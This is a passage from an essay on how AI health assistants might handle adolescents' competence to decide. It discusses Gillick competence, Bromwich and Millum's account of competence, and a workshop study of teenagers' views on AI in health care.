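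An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues the opposite, that AI companions should be banned for everyone under 18, because the harms come from products designed to mirror users' emotions and agree with them. This is a serious objection to an individual test, since a 17-year-old who understands how flattery works and can explain the risk of dependence could still become dependent.

Adults can be vulnerable too. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends that European law treat cognitive vulnerability as something that varies among all users with age, mental health and circumstances, rather than as a fixed status of certain groups. On that view, adults' vulnerability is a reason for companies to make their designs safer for everyone, rather than to protect teenagers less.

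Philosophers also disagree about what a person needs before others must not interfere with her decisions. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue that competence combines two rights: the power to permit something, such as an operation, and a claim against others interfering with one's decisions for one's own good. They think the power requires only the capacity to value things, while the claim requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for one's decisions.

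One of their examples is Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. When a nurse offers him the option of donating plasma instead, he can't remember the difference long enough to compare the two. By Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities, he could not consent even to giving blood, which seems wrong. But it also seems wrong to let him decide alone whether to join an early trial of a cancer drug that he mistakenly believes will cure him. Children raise the same problem, because a typical eight-year-old can buy a toy or agree to a hug but lacks the four abilities for most decisions.

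This view could explain how a 14-year-old's permission can be valid while adults may still step in to protect her, which is close to the English position on competent minors. It also suggests why nobody tests adults on every decision. Their claim against interference depends on a general ability to answer for what they do, and they don't lose that ability by misunderstanding one treatment, such as an inhaler. However, many 16-year-olds can also answer for what they do, so the view gives no particular support to a threshold of 18.

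An assistant can reduce the unfairness without making adults pass a test. Teach-back can reveal a misunderstanding at any age, so the assistant could offer it to the adult who has confused his inhalers, explain the difference, and then respect his decision.

### Having a say without the final say

All of these arguments concern who decides. In *Gillick competence: an inadequate guide to the ethics of involving adolescents in decision-making*, Bart, Hall and Gillam (2024) object that having the final say is only a small part of being involved. They argue that *Gillick* helps only when someone needs to clarify who has legal authority, and even then only if several conditions are met, so in most adolescent health care situations it offers no guidance on how to involve the patient. Clinicians who rely on it too heavily may therefore involve adolescents less, and Bart, Hall and Gillam want clinicians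 to develop broader frameworks.

This is a good warning against building an assistant around a pass-or-fail test. A girl who fails the inhaler test can still say that singing matters to her, choose between two options her nurse would accept, and decide how to raise the subject with her mother. Passing also does not guarantee that anyone listens, as the first hearing in *Re S* showed.

The Singapore Medical Association's *The Best Interest and Gillick Competence Principle* similarly favours a collaborative model of care. It says this model should produce better results and more lasting trust, though it takes more skill and effort. The weakness of any such model is that adults can listen politely and then do what they already intended. *Gillick* matters most when a girl and her parents still disagree after everyone has had a say, and more consultation will not settle who decides.

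In workshops in the summer of 2025, the 23 teenagers in *From Efficiency to Meaning* imagined that their mothers had coeliac disease, and then that they had symptoms themselves. They wanted to make the final choice about what to do next, but they strongly preferred a human doctor to make the diagnosis, and one boy wanted the AI to remind him not to confirm things by himself. Many, including a 16-year-old who was worried about sounding awkward, wanted help starting a conversation with a trusted adult. Others saw no need for AI at that point because they could talk to their mothers. Most also wanted to share health data within the family.

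Some of them trusted AI too readily. One boy said he fully trusted it, and another believed it looked up information online rather than generating it. A teenager who believes this could explain a treatment accurately and still rely too much on what the assistant told her. Any test of understanding should therefore check that she knows the assistant can be wrong.

The researchers recruited participants through summer programmes on subjects such as healthcare careers and computer science, and participants needed their parents' consent. The researchers chose an illness that was serious but not life-threatening, and no scenario involved a teenager who wanted to keep a secret from a parent. The pupils who told Fazel and colleagues that they had gone without support so their parents wouldn't find out might have designed something quite different.
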